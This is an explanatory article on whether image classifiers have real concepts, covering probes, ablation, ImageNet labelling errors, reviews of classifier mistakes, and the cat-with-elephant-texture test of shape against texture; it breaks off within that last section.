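# Conceptual understanding in image classifiers, and whether later systems stop making the same category errors

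## What a vision classifier computes, and what it would mean for it to have a concept

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns an image to one or more named categories, such as "cow" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Their adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Scores rose quickly, and in 2017, the last year of the annual ImageNet competition, 29 of the 38 teams passed 95% by the competition's measure. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes that level as equal to human performance or better.

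A score like that measures how often a classifier gives the right name, but it is very little help in explaining why. A classifier that outputs "cow" may be responding to the animal or to the meadow under it, and either would produce the right name on most photographs of cows. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such networks have anything that deserves to be called a concept of a cow. Much of the disagreement depends on how a classifier gets from a photograph to a word.

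### From pixels to an answer

Image classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue, so a colour photograph of a cow shrunk to this size enters the classifier as a list of 150,528 numbers, none of which is marked as part of the cow.

A layer is one step in the chain of computations from pixels to answer. It multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing negative ones with zero. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into corners, stretches of hide or the curve of a horn, and then into larger arrangements. The list of numbers a layer produces for an image is that layer's representation of the image.

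The last step, the readout, turns the final representation into a category. It computes a score for each category, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in that representation. Suppose the scores are 5 for "cow", 3 for "horse" and 2 for "sheep". A function called softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier outputs "cow". The percentages sum to 100%, apart from rounding, whatever the picture shows, so even a photograph of a teacup would be scored as some mixture of cow, horse and sheep.

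The encoder consists of all the layers before the readout. A mistake can arise in either part. The encoder may lose the information that distinguishes a cow from a horse, or the readout may give that information no weight.

A training program sets the weights. For each labelled photograph, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score of the correct label, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that score. It repeats this millions of times. In a classifier of this kind, only the labels connect the output "cow" to cows.

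### Four kinds of system

A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image. A filter might be a three-by-three grid of weights that gives a large sum wherever it covers a vertical edge. Many CNNs also contain pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, so an edge still registers if it shifts by a pixel or two. In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Buckner traces the design to Neocognitron, a 1979 network that Kunihiko Fukushima modelled on two types of cell in the cat's visual cortex.

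A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches (49 if each is 32 pixels wide) and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, attention computes how much information each token should take from every other token, so even the first layer can combine information from opposite corners of the image. An additional token, the CLS (classification) token, doesn't correspond to any patch. It collects information from the other tokens, and the readout usually uses only this token.

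An image-text model has one encoder for images and another for text. Training on captioned images pulls the representation of each image towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. OpenAI's CLIP learned this way from 400 million images, and Google's SigLIP is a later model of the same type. To classify a photograph, a user writes the category names as short captions ("a photo of a cow") and picks the caption whose representation is closest to the image's. The user can change the list of categories without retraining the model.

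A multimodal language model joins an image encoder to a language model. A small network converts the encoder's output into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model then produces an answer word by word, such as "a cow", "a Hereford lying down" or "too blurred to tell". Because the system has no fixed list of categories and no single readout, the source of a mistake is harder to find.

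### Which mistakes count as category errors

A category error here is a misclassification that a person who has the concept would not make. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives two examples from earlier experiments, in which an overturned school bus on a wintry road was labelled "snowplow" and an umbrella with a honeycomb pattern was labelled "chainlink fence". Mixing up two breeds of terrier is not a category error in this sense, because many people who know what a dog is do the same. Errors like those with the bus and the umbrella suggest reliance on a surface cue, meaning a property such as texture, colour, background or written text that is associated with a category but does not make a thing a member of it.

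In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle used "category mistake" to mean putting something in the wrong logical type. He imagined a visitor to Oxford who tours the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The visitor treats the University as one more building, when it is the way those institutions are organised. Labelling a bus "snowplow" is a different kind of error, because the answer is false but of the right type.

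### Why correct answers leave the category open

Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every horse on sand. A classifier that separates them perfectly may have learned to tell cows from horses, or grass from sand. Testing it on new photographs taken in the same places will not show which.

In *Magical Categories*, an essay about machine intelligence, Yudkowsky counts the possible ways to categorise black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, each black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. In the broadest sense, a category is any division of those images into members and non-members, and there are 2^(2^65,536) such divisions. Each new labelled example rules out half of the remaining divisions. No realistic number of examples would come close to leaving only one, so the result must also depend on inductive bias, the tendency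 of a learning method to favour some rules over others that fit the examples equally well.

In the essay, Yudkowsky criticized Bill Hibbard's proposal to have machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to build the result into more powerful machines as their goal. He objected that a training set of smiles, frowns, cats and boats fits a category that includes microscopic smiley faces just as well as one that excludes them. Hibbard thought it unfair to assume that a machine would be so poor at an easy distinction. Yudkowsky answered that the distinction is easy only for someone who already knows which category the labeller had in mind.

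Yudkowsky also retells a story, which "might or might not be fact", about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The network classified all 100 held-out photographs correctly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days.

The counting argument shows that data alone cannot fix the category, but not that real networks settle on a wrong one. Their inductive bias might happen to favour roughly the divisions that people use. Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment that bears on this, in which Malhotra and co-workers inserted a single pixel into each photograph at a position correlated with its category. The networks learned to classify by the pixel instead of the object, even when a person could barely see the pixel. The experiment produced, under controlled conditions, much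 the same error as in the tank story, which may be a legend.

### Three grades of evidence for a concept

**Behaviour.** The most direct test is to change a surface cue without changing the object's category and see whether the classifier still labels it correctly, for example by showing it a cow on a beach instead of on grass.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, tried to remove all useful surface cues. They filled images with random black and white pixels, drew a square outline in the middle, and trained networks to tell complete outlines from outlines with one flipped pixel. CNNs told a complete square from pure noise at least 99.96% of the time. When they had to detect the one-pixel gap, they scored above 99% on small images but fell to chance once the images passed a certain width. For ResNet-50, a CNN with fifty layers, that width was 61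 pixels after training on 5,000 images per class and 209 pixels after training on 40,000. Three vision transformers had all failed by 89 pixels. Peng and colleagues conclude that extra data let the networks memorise more patterns without learning what a closed square is, and that high ImageNet accuracy does not prove that a network has a concept.

The failure is clear enough, but the theory behind it is weaker. The theory relies on a distance that measures how much the edits that turn one class into the other differ from the edits that reverse the change. If the permitted edit is "flip this pixel", the distance is zero. But any two black-and-white images of the same size, including a cat and a dog, can be turned into each other by flipping the same set of pixels. The distance also depends on which edits are permitted. If they are "make this pixel black" and "make this pixel white", the paper's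 theorem implies that the distance between a closed square and its broken version is one. So the experiment shows that networks generalise badly on a rule that can be stated in one sentence, but it doesn't settle whether they lack a concept.

Because a wrong answer does not show where in the network the fault lies, researchers examine its layers with probes. A **probe** is a simple classifier that they train on a layer's representation, keeping the network fixed, to test whether some piece of information can be read from it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, in which the probe is a weighted sum, and found that categories became steadily easier to separate from one layer to the next.

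*Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent. A successful probe doesn't show that the classifier uses the information, either. An elaborate probe may learn a function that the rest of the network could never compute. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common preference for linear probes, and this is one reason for it. But even a linear probe can pick up information that the classifier never uses. Some of it may be left over from earlier processing, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks.

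For example, a toy classifier could represent each image with two numbers, g and c. g is 1 if there is grass and otherwise 0, and c is 1 if there is a cow-shaped animal and otherwise 0. The readout computes 4g − 2 and outputs "cow" if the result is positive and "horse" otherwise. A probe trained on the same representation computes 4c − 2.

| Photograph | g | c | Classifier (4g − 2) | Probe (4c − 2) |
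|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | +2, "cow" | +2, "cow" |
| Cow on sand | 0 | 1 | −2, "horse" | +2, "cow" |
| Horse on grass | 1 | 0 | +2, "cow" | −2, "horse" |
| Horse on sand | 0 | 0 | −2, "horse" | −2, "horse" |

The probe is right in all four cases and the classifier in two. If the training photographs showed only cows on grass and horses on sand, the classifier made no errors until it was shown a photograph of a cow on a beach.

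**Ablation** means switching off part of a network to see whether its answers depend on that part. In the toy classifier, setting c to zero changes no score. Setting g to zero makes every score −2, so both "cow" answers disappear. If the readout instead gives c a little weight and computes 4g + c − 2, the four scores become 3, −1, 2 and −2. Switching off c then lowers two of the scores by one point but still changes no answer. Dependence comes in degrees, and an experimenter has to say whether they are measuring changes in scores or in answers.

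In real networks the effect is often partial. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing the direction a probe had found in a language model changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of test statements, compared with 0.7% after removing a few random features. The direction therefore influenced the model's behaviour, but on most statements the model behaved the same without it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives the clearest example in a vision network of a mismatch between what a probe can read and what affects the answer. Huang and Chang trained a twelve-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes per image until it made no errors. They then used activation patching, a relative of ablation that copies part of one image's representation into the computation for another. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count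 from a single object's token with over 90% accuracy, but swapping that token did not change the answer. Swapping it in the middle layers could change the answer from one to two, even though the probe did much worse there. Probe accuracy on the CLS token passed 90% by the middle layers, but the token had no influence on the answer until the end. The experiment used one small model and artificial images, though the pattern held across 20 pairs of images. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar result in the multimodal model Chameleon-7B, where a probe succeeded at every layer while interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

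Ablation also has weaknesses. If a network carries the same information in two places, removing one copy may change nothing, and crude removal can disrupt computations that have little to do with the question. Ablation can also show a clear dependence on the wrong feature, as it does with the toy classifier, which relies on grass. Evidence for a concept of cow must show that the network carries information about the cow itself, that its answers depend on that information, and that they remain correct when the grass is gone.

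### Abstraction, human vision and competence

Buckner offers the most developed case that deep networks achieve something concept-like. He starts from John Locke's puzzle about the general idea of a triangle, which has to cover triangles with and without a right angle, and with equal and unequal sides. Locke described it as "all and none of these at once". Buckner suggests that such an idea is a region in a space of representations rather than a picture. Photographs of a cow from the front and from behind differ in almost every pixel. Engineers call differences of angle, size and position nuisance variation, because they change the pixels but not the category. In a deep network, filters detect different forms of a feature, and pooling discards which form was present. After many layers, the representations of cows are closer to one another than to those of horses. The more nuisance variation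 a representation tolerates, relative to some range of tasks, the more abstract it is.

Buckner's evidence includes chairs, which computer vision systems had long struggled to recognize. Several CNNs picked them out in cluttered photographs with 50 to 70% accuracy. Buckner's claim covers only category representations in an individual system, not concepts in the fuller sense, which would require shared and objective standards of correctness. Buckner's later book is bolder. According to *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on the book, it aims to show that suitable networks can explain a wide range of human and animal faculties.

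The phrase "relative to some range of tasks" is a problem because it lets a grass detector that works in every season, from every camera angle and in every kind of light count as highly abstract. Buckner explains how a network can group very different images together, which earlier empiricists never managed to do for the mind, but the account does not guarantee that cows are what those images have in common. Buckner also cites a finding that information about properties such as size and position is most accessible in the deepest layers, which fits poorly with the idea that layers discard what is irrelevant.

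Bowers and colleagues dispute a different claim, that deep networks are the best available models of human vision. The main evidence for that claim is that networks predict many human errors and many brain recordings. Bowers and colleagues reply that a digital clock perfectly predicts a mechanical clock even though the two work on different principles. They also cite a simulation in which Dujmović and co-workers trained a network to classify photographs by patches of pixels added to them. When the patches were in certain positions, the network's representations resembled recordings from a macaque's visual cortex as closely as a normally trained network's did. Bowers and colleagues therefore want controlled experiments that vary one property at a time. They list many that networks fail, including tests of reliance on texture and tests with adversarial examples, which are images altered or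 built to cause a wrong answer.

Schrimpf and co-authors replied that the critics had offered no alternative models. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended networks as a general framework for psychology that can cover individual phenomena as well as the broader field. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) looked to new data and learning algorithms for improvement. Much of this dispute can be set aside when asking whether a network has a concept, because a network might identify cows by a process that no brain uses and still be right about the cow on the beach. The demand for controlled experiments still applies.

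Firestone worries about the opposite mistake, concluding too quickly from a strange failure that a system lacks a capacity. A system may know something (its competence) but fail to show it in what it does (its performance) because of other limits. Infants, for example, drop their toys because they lack motor control, but they know something about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Firestone argues that a fair comparison gives machines human limits, gives people machine limits, or fits the task to each. This matters for classifiers with a closed list of labels, because softmax must divide 100% among the listed categories, and none of them means "resembles a crossword puzzle but isn't one". In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people who had to choose from such a list picked the network's label for seemingly meaningless patterns more often than chance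 would predict, though Bowers and colleagues argue that more careful experiments overturn this result.

Some failures remain even when the comparison with people is fair. Kim and co-workers trained nine CNNs to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Because people and networks chose between the same two labels and the images were plain, Firestone accepts this as a real gap in competence, at least for those networks. Earlier work had suggested that networks need feedback from later layers to earlier ones for such tasks, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary.

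The toy classifier fits Firestone's distinction badly. Its encoder preserves all the information needed to tell a cow from a horse, but its readout gives that information no weight. One could say either that the classifier has a hidden competence or that it lacks the competence. New readout weights would fix it, whereas a classifier whose encoder had lost the animal's shape would need its encoder retrained.

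## The mistakes left on ImageNet

ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images on which researchers usually test classifiers, includes a photograph of an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". A classifier that answered "bagel" was marked wrong. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, thought the answer reasonable and checked all of the classifier's other supposed mistakes. They had some reason to doubt the scoring, because human raters for *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had judged a significant fraction of leading models' "mistakes" to be correct.

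### One classifier's mistakes, reviewed by hand

The classifier, ViT-3B, is a vision transformer with three billion weights. It was trained first on a very large Google image collection and then on ImageNet's training set, and its top-1 accuracy was 89.5%. Top-1 accuracy normally allows only one correct label per image, so Vasudevan and colleagues used 20,000 validation images for which an earlier panel had listed the other acceptable labels. They measured multi-label accuracy, which counts any listed label as correct. ViT-3B scored 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

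Five reviewers went through all 676 mistakes. They compared each image with others in the same category and searched the web when that didn't help. In one case they identified the city behind a yellow car from a bridge, found pictures of that city's taxis, and concluded that "taxi" was right. They struck out 298 mistakes because the answer was correct, the image was unclear or the original label was wrong, which left 378.

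The reviewers called a mistake major if a person who understands the category definitions would find it obviously wrong, which is close to the definition of a category error used here. For example, ViT-3B answered "jigsaw puzzle" for another photograph labelled "dough", in which the pieces of dough look a little like jigsaw pieces. Calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees, another breed of dog, was a minor mistake. About 41% of the 378 mistakes, or 155 images, were major. Counting all of the original 676 as category errors would therefore overstate the number more than fourfold.

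They also sorted the mistakes into four types.

| Type of mistake | Share of the 378 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: the classifier confuses two similar categories | 64.0% | A wall clock, answer "sundial" |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary: the object belongs to none of the 1,000 categories and the classifier names a similar one | 14.3% | A chinchilla in a photograph labelled "syringe", answer "hamster" |
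| Spurious correlation: the answer fits the surroundings and no such object is there | 13.8% | A desk with a monitor and mouse, answer "desktop computer" |
| Non-prototypical: the object is an unusual member of its category and resembles another | 7.9% | An odd-looking stove, answer "hamper" |

The chinchilla mistake is partly due to the closed list of names, which was Firestone's complaint about such tests. Spurious correlations look more like a missing concept. Vasudevan and colleagues tried to trace a few of them by finding the ten training images whose representations were most similar to that of an image ViT-3B had got wrong. For a plate rack that the model called "dishwasher", eight of the ten showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view, and the ones printed in the paper are all labelled "dishwasher", so the model had more or less learned the labels it was given. For a hammer standing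 upright outdoors that the model called "shovel", all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

On a smaller set of 1,000 images, ViT-3B scored 97.8% and the best human labeller 97.4%. The human scored higher on man-made objects, 99.0% to 98.1%, so a classifier can match a person's overall accuracy and still make category errors.

Vasudevan and colleagues then built a small test from the major mistakes. They ran three more models, each trained differently, on the 155 images where ViT-3B had made such a mistake, and kept the 68 on which at least three of the four models did. They called this set ImageNet-M and expected future models to get nearly all of it right. ViT-3B scores zero because the set contains only images it got wrong. Among models not used in the selection, most of the older ones, from AlexNet to the ResNets, got between 10 and 25 right. The best, an image-text model called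 CoCa that was further trained on ImageNet, got 42. AlexNet is far weaker than ViT-3B and scores higher here only because of how the images were chosen, which is a general problem with test sets made of failures.

Nobody appears to have published ImageNet-M scores for newer models, although testing a model on its 68 images would take very little time. The figure of 42 is from 2022 and is a poor guide to current systems.

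### Milder mistakes as accuracy rises

A panel of five can review one or two models. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) replaced the panel with a program and applied it to 962 models. The program assigns each error the mildest explanation that fits. It first sets aside answers that are correct because two categories overlap or because they name a second object in the image. Then it checks whether the answer and the label belong to the same group of similar categories, as "cornet" and "French horn" do. Next it checks for objects that have no ImageNet category, then for unusual examples that Vasudevan's panel had marked, and then for pairs of categories that often appear together, such as ski masks and skis. It classifies the remaining errors as severe failures.

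Across the 962 models, severe failures made up a smaller share of errors as accuracy rose. For man-made objects, this share fell about three times as steeply once top-1 accuracy passed 80%. Models trained on more images also tended to have fewer severe failures than other models of the same accuracy. More accurate models have therefore usually made fewer and milder mistakes, and one would expect the same of later systems.

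However, "severe" here means only that the program found no explanation for the mistake. The program assigned an explanation to 316 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes, and the type matched the human panel's in 73% of those. Agreement was much lower for spurious correlations. Of the 52 mistakes the panel put in that class, the program put only 7 there, and labeled 23 as severe and 22 as fine-grained. The overall trend therefore deserves more trust than the program's figures for spurious correlations, which show them growing to about 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects.

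Vasudevan and colleagues saw no clear trend when they compared ViT-3B with a slightly better model, Greedy Soups. Major mistakes made up 40.7% of ViT-3B's errors and 35.7% of Greedy Soups' errors, but chance could easily produce that difference when each model made a few hundred errors. This result is compatible with the trend across hundreds of models of very different quality, which may not show up between two good ones.

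A 2024 version of Peychev's paper adds results for ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs picked because ResNet-50 classifiers misclassified them. Of the 962 models, 801 scored below 30% on ImageNet-A, but the gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy narrowed quickly once ImageNet accuracy passed 80%.

### Whether better models keep the old mistakes

A later system might fix some of its predecessor's mistakes and keep the rest, or it might make different ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, the two were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

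Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, measured how often the weaker model of a pair is right where the stronger one is wrong. The rate was below 9% of images for every pair, and below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. Later papers summarise this by calling the stronger model's mistakes a subset of the weaker one's.

Two models can share most of their mistakes even though the stronger one gets some images wrong that the weaker one gets right. Suppose one model is 80% accurate and another 70%. If their mistakes were independent, the weaker model would be right and the stronger wrong on 14% of images (0.7 × 0.2). If the real figure is 4%, their mistakes overlap much more than they would by chance, but that 4% is still a fifth of the stronger model's mistakes. For example, before reviewers checked its new answers, Greedy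 Soups had corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes and made 170 on images that ViT-3B had got right. The reviewers later accepted many of those new answers, but not all.

The subset pattern also depends on how the models were trained. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 models and found that the more their training differed, the fewer mistakes they shared. Changing the training data had the largest effect. Combining ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) with the image-text model ALIGN (75.5%) raised accuracy to 83.4%, which requires each model to be right, and fairly confident, on many images the other gets wrong. CLIP did better on man-made things and ResNet-50 on nature. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) also found that the models that hold up unusually well on new kinds of image are the ones that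 break the subset pattern.

A successor trained in much the same way will probably keep many of the old mistakes and fix the rest as its accuracy improves. A system trained on different data may lose some of the old mistakes and make new ones. In either case, a higher score does not show that a particular mistake is gone, so someone has to test the later system for it.

### How the labels went wrong

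Vasudevan's panel reviewed only answers that counted as wrong. If an image was mislabeled and the classifier gave the same incorrect label, the answer counted as correct and the panel didn't review it.

Many of ImageNet's labels turned out to be false. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) trace these errors to how the dataset was built. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and collected web images for each one. Paid online workers then saw each image with a proposed label and confirmed whether the object was there, but were not offered alternative labels. A worker who saw a tiger labeled "tiger cat" could easily let it pass, although WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat and ImageNet has a separate category for tigers. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, classified 23.8% of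 the training images labeled "tiger cat" as tigers, and Kisel and colleagues take that as an estimate of how many really are.

Other categories have different faults. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate categories for what is now the same thing. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the category contains pictures of sunglasses. The training images for "canoe" mostly show canoes, while the validation images show only kayaks.

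Several groups had tried to correct the validation labels, but their corrections differed. Of the validation images, 57.2% had been reviewed by more than one study, but the studies gave identical labels to only 33% of the full set.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the images from scratch. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related categories, studying the images and writing working definitions before labelling anything. They then drew a box around every immediately noticeable object that belonged to one of the 1,000 categories. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. 8.3% of images belonged in a different category, and another 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000.

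They also found that 33.3% of images had more than one valid label. Earlier studies put this figure between 11.0% and 21.6%, so the result depends heavily on how hard the annotators look. Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators to label every visible object, but stopped when the annotators began zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide.

### GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 under both sets of labels

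Volkov and colleagues tested ten systems on the old and the new labels. EVA-02, the most accurate on both, is a vision transformer that learned its categories from ImageNet's training labels. GPT-5.4 is a multimodal language model that OpenAI introduced in 2026. The figures below are percentages correct, excluding images that show none of the 1,000 categories.

| Images and labels | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
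|---|---|---|
| All images, old labels | 72.5 | 91.3 |
| All images, new labels | 77.6 | 91.4 |
| One valid label, old label right (28,685 images) | 80.9 | 96.9 |
| One valid label, old label wrong (2,763 images) | 46.1 | 35.6 |
| Several valid labels, old label wrong (1,387 images) | 40.2 | 29.8 |

The new labels cut EVA-02's lead from 18.8 points to 13.7, so roughly a quarter of the lead came from the old labels. On images whose old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 was about ten points ahead of EVA-02.

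Part of the remaining gap may come from how answers are matched to ImageNet's category names, and have little to do with how well the models recognize images. EVA-02 chooses directly from the 1,000 categories, and it was trained on more than a million examples of how ImageNet uses those names. GPT-5.4 gave free-text answers, which a text encoder then matched to the nearest category name, so a sensible answer could still be assigned to the wrong category.

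Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured how much the question format affects accuracy, using the older GPT-4o. On a sample of 625 images, it matched the old label 74.7% of the time when it had to choose among all 1,000 names. It scored 99.6% when it chose between the right name and three random ones, and 90.7% when the three wrong names were ones that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one.

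None of these figures is a count of category errors. The first includes confusions between similar breeds or similar tools. The second misses even gross mistakes, because the wrong name the model would otherwise have given is rarely among the four options. When the old label was false, GPT-4o still chose it almost every time in that test, because no other option was better.

### Have classifiers learned the wrong labels?

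EVA-02 may have scored low on wrongly labelled images simply because those images are difficult. The answers it gave are more informative than the scores. Kisel and colleagues' study of multimodal models covers 625 categories, with 2,972 images whose old label was wrong, and its published accuracies are enough to estimate how often each system repeated the false label.

| System | Source of its categories | Repeats the false old label | Gives a valid new label | Gives neither |
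|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet training labels | 1,800 | 840 | 332 |
| DINOv3, nearest images | ImageNet training labels | 1,597 | 845 | 530 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Category names | 1,416 | 1,025 | 531 |
| DINOv3, text version | Category names | 1,303 | 1,084 | 585 |
| GPT-4o | Category names | 1,128 | 1,131 | 713 |

EVA-02 repeated the false label about twice as often as it gave a valid one, while GPT-4o did each equally often. Some of the false labels are natural confusions, such as "canoe" for a kayak, which a system might make without having seen ImageNet's labels. GPT-4o's 1,128 repeats give a rough idea of how many false labels are of this kind, though OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data, so GPT-4o may have seen those labels too.

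Both DINOv3 rows use encoders that learned without labels. One version takes its category from the most similar ImageNet training images, and the other compares the image with category names. The first version, which relies on ImageNet's labels, repeated about 300 more of the false labels than the second. The encoders differ in size, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that much of the error comes from the readout, the step that turns the encoder's output into a category.

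The new labels are also doubtful. In a second pass, annotators reviewed these images again alongside predictions from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, shown without the models' names. They judged the new label completely wrong in about half of the images that had a single new label and where GPT-4o disputed it.

A smaller case avoids that problem. An expert relabelled 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets. On the 112 whose old label was right, SigLIP 2 scored 92.9%, EVA-02 90.2% and GPT-4o 88.4%. On the 47 whose old label was wrong, SigLIP 2 scored 89.4%, GPT-4o 74.5% and EVA-02 57.5%. SigLIP 2 and GPT-4o had some help, because they work from category names and received a corrected name for "black-footed ferret", an old category that consists almost entirely of domestic ferrets.

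The best evidence that conflicting training labels cause some of these mistakes comes from Vasudevan and colleagues. They found 797 validation images that also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set under different labels. When they removed the copies and retrained the models, top-1 accuracy on those images rose from 26.9% to 40.2% for ResNet-50, but only from 42.5% to 45.1% for ViT-3B. Networks therefore memorize the labels of particular images, though the large model with extensive pretraining did so much less.

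Supervised classifiers have learned some of ImageNet's labeling errors, which raises their top-1 accuracy. A classifier that calls a tiger a "tiger cat" makes a category error but is scored as correct under the old labels.

### Cropped objects, toys and printed words

Volkov and colleagues used the new boxes to crop 96,051 separate objects from the photographs. On these crops, EVA-02's score fell from 91.4% to 58.0%. The team did not test GPT-5.4 on the crops, but the score of Gemma 4, an open multimodal model from Google, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, slightly above EVA-02's.

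Losing the surrounding scene probably explains part of the fall, since classifiers often rely on it. Many of the objects are also small, and EVA-02 was trained on whole photographs. In another test, Volkov and colleagues widened each box until it almost touched the next object, which kept 82% of the image on average. EVA-02 still scored only 77.8%, and Gemma 4 scored 65.8%. However, many of these crops show the less prominent object in a picture, and on the full image a classifier could be marked correct for naming the other one.

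The annotators tagged toys, drawings and other imitations. In 410 photographs, the only labelled object was an imitation, and all ten systems did worse on these than on single-label images in general. EVA-02 dropped 4.2 points to 87.3%, and EfficientNetV2, a CNN, dropped 9.8 points to 79.0%. GPT-5.4 dropped only 2.3 points, or about nine images, which could be due to chance, but its score of 75.6% was the lowest of the three. A system with a small drop classifies imitations about as accurately as real objects, but it may not be especially accurate on either.

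In 284 photographs, a person has to read text to identify the object. GPT-5.4 scored 87.3% on these, 9.5 points above its usual level, and SigLIP 2 reached 96.5%. EfficientNetV2 scored 6.7 points below its usual level. Volkov and colleagues attribute the gains to training that links images with language. EVA-02 also gained 3.9 points, so a system can benefit from the printed words without answering in words.

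### Settling the labels first

Identifying a classifier's category errors requires first deciding which labels are correct for each image. A third of ImageNet's validation images need a list of correct labels instead of a single one. For 3.8% of them, the list is empty because none of the 1,000 labels is correct.

Volkov and colleagues also had to decide what each category name covers, and they based this on the images. One category is defined in WordNet as the spike of a cereal plant, but nearly all its images show corn in the American sense, so they had to settle the definition before labelling anything. This approach preserves the old images and keeps new results comparable with earlier ones, but a model that works from the original name and takes it in its ordinary sense may lose marks. Their annotators also kept asking whether a toy gun is a gun. Such objects were given the ordinary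 label and an extra tag, so that mistakes on them can be treated separately.

*ImageNet-X* (2022) describes what is unusual about each image. Annotators compared every validation image with three typical members of its category and chose from sixteen factors to describe how it differed, including pose, style and whether something blocks the view. These annotations can help explain a classifier's mistake, but they cannot establish that it made one, because the project kept the original labels.

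Even a perfect list of labels wouldn't show how serious each mistake is. It shows that "sundial" is wrong for a wall clock, but not whether a person who knows what clocks are might make the same mistake. Vasudevan's panel judged each case separately. Peychev and colleagues fixed their 161 groups of similar categories in advance, by asking whether an untrained person could reasonably confuse the members. Their method gives the same result every time, and anyone who disagrees with a group can change it and recount.

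The reviewers also need to check answers that match the existing label, or they will miss the tiger cats. Models can help find suspicious cases, but they may influence the result. Volkov's annotators saw model predictions while they worked. In the later checking phase, those predictions came from multimodal language models, the same kind of system that gained most from the new labels.

Test sets derived from ImageNet have the same faults. Volkov and colleagues took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agreed and counted how often the models' shared answer differed from the label. The two differed in at most about 5% of cases on ImageNet with its new labels, compared with 13.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings, and 14.8% on ImageNet-A. From the excess over the ImageNet rate, they estimate that at least 2,861 of the 50,889 sketches and 433 of the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A have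 wrong labels.

Those minimums assume that the two models give the same wrong answer no more often on the derived sets than on ImageNet. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. On one leaderboard, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and more accurate models agreed more often. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, so its estimate may include mistakes that GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 share.

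## The cat with elephant skin, a test of shape against texture

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both fit the label "cat", so we can't tell which one a classifier relies on, even if it labels every such photograph correctly. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) by making images with the shape of one category and the texture of another. Their best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but ResNet-50's top three answers were "Indian elephant" (63.9%), "indri" (a kind of lemur) and "black swan".

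The images cover 16 everyday categories, including cat, bear, car, clock and bottle. Geirhos and colleagues used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They used only pictures that four CNNs had all classified correctly. They combined the objects with the textures by style transfer, a technique that adjusts an image using a trained network's responses to it. The image is changed until the layout of those responses matches the object photograph and statistics that ignore position, such as which filters tend to respond together, match the texture picture. This gave them 1,280 images.

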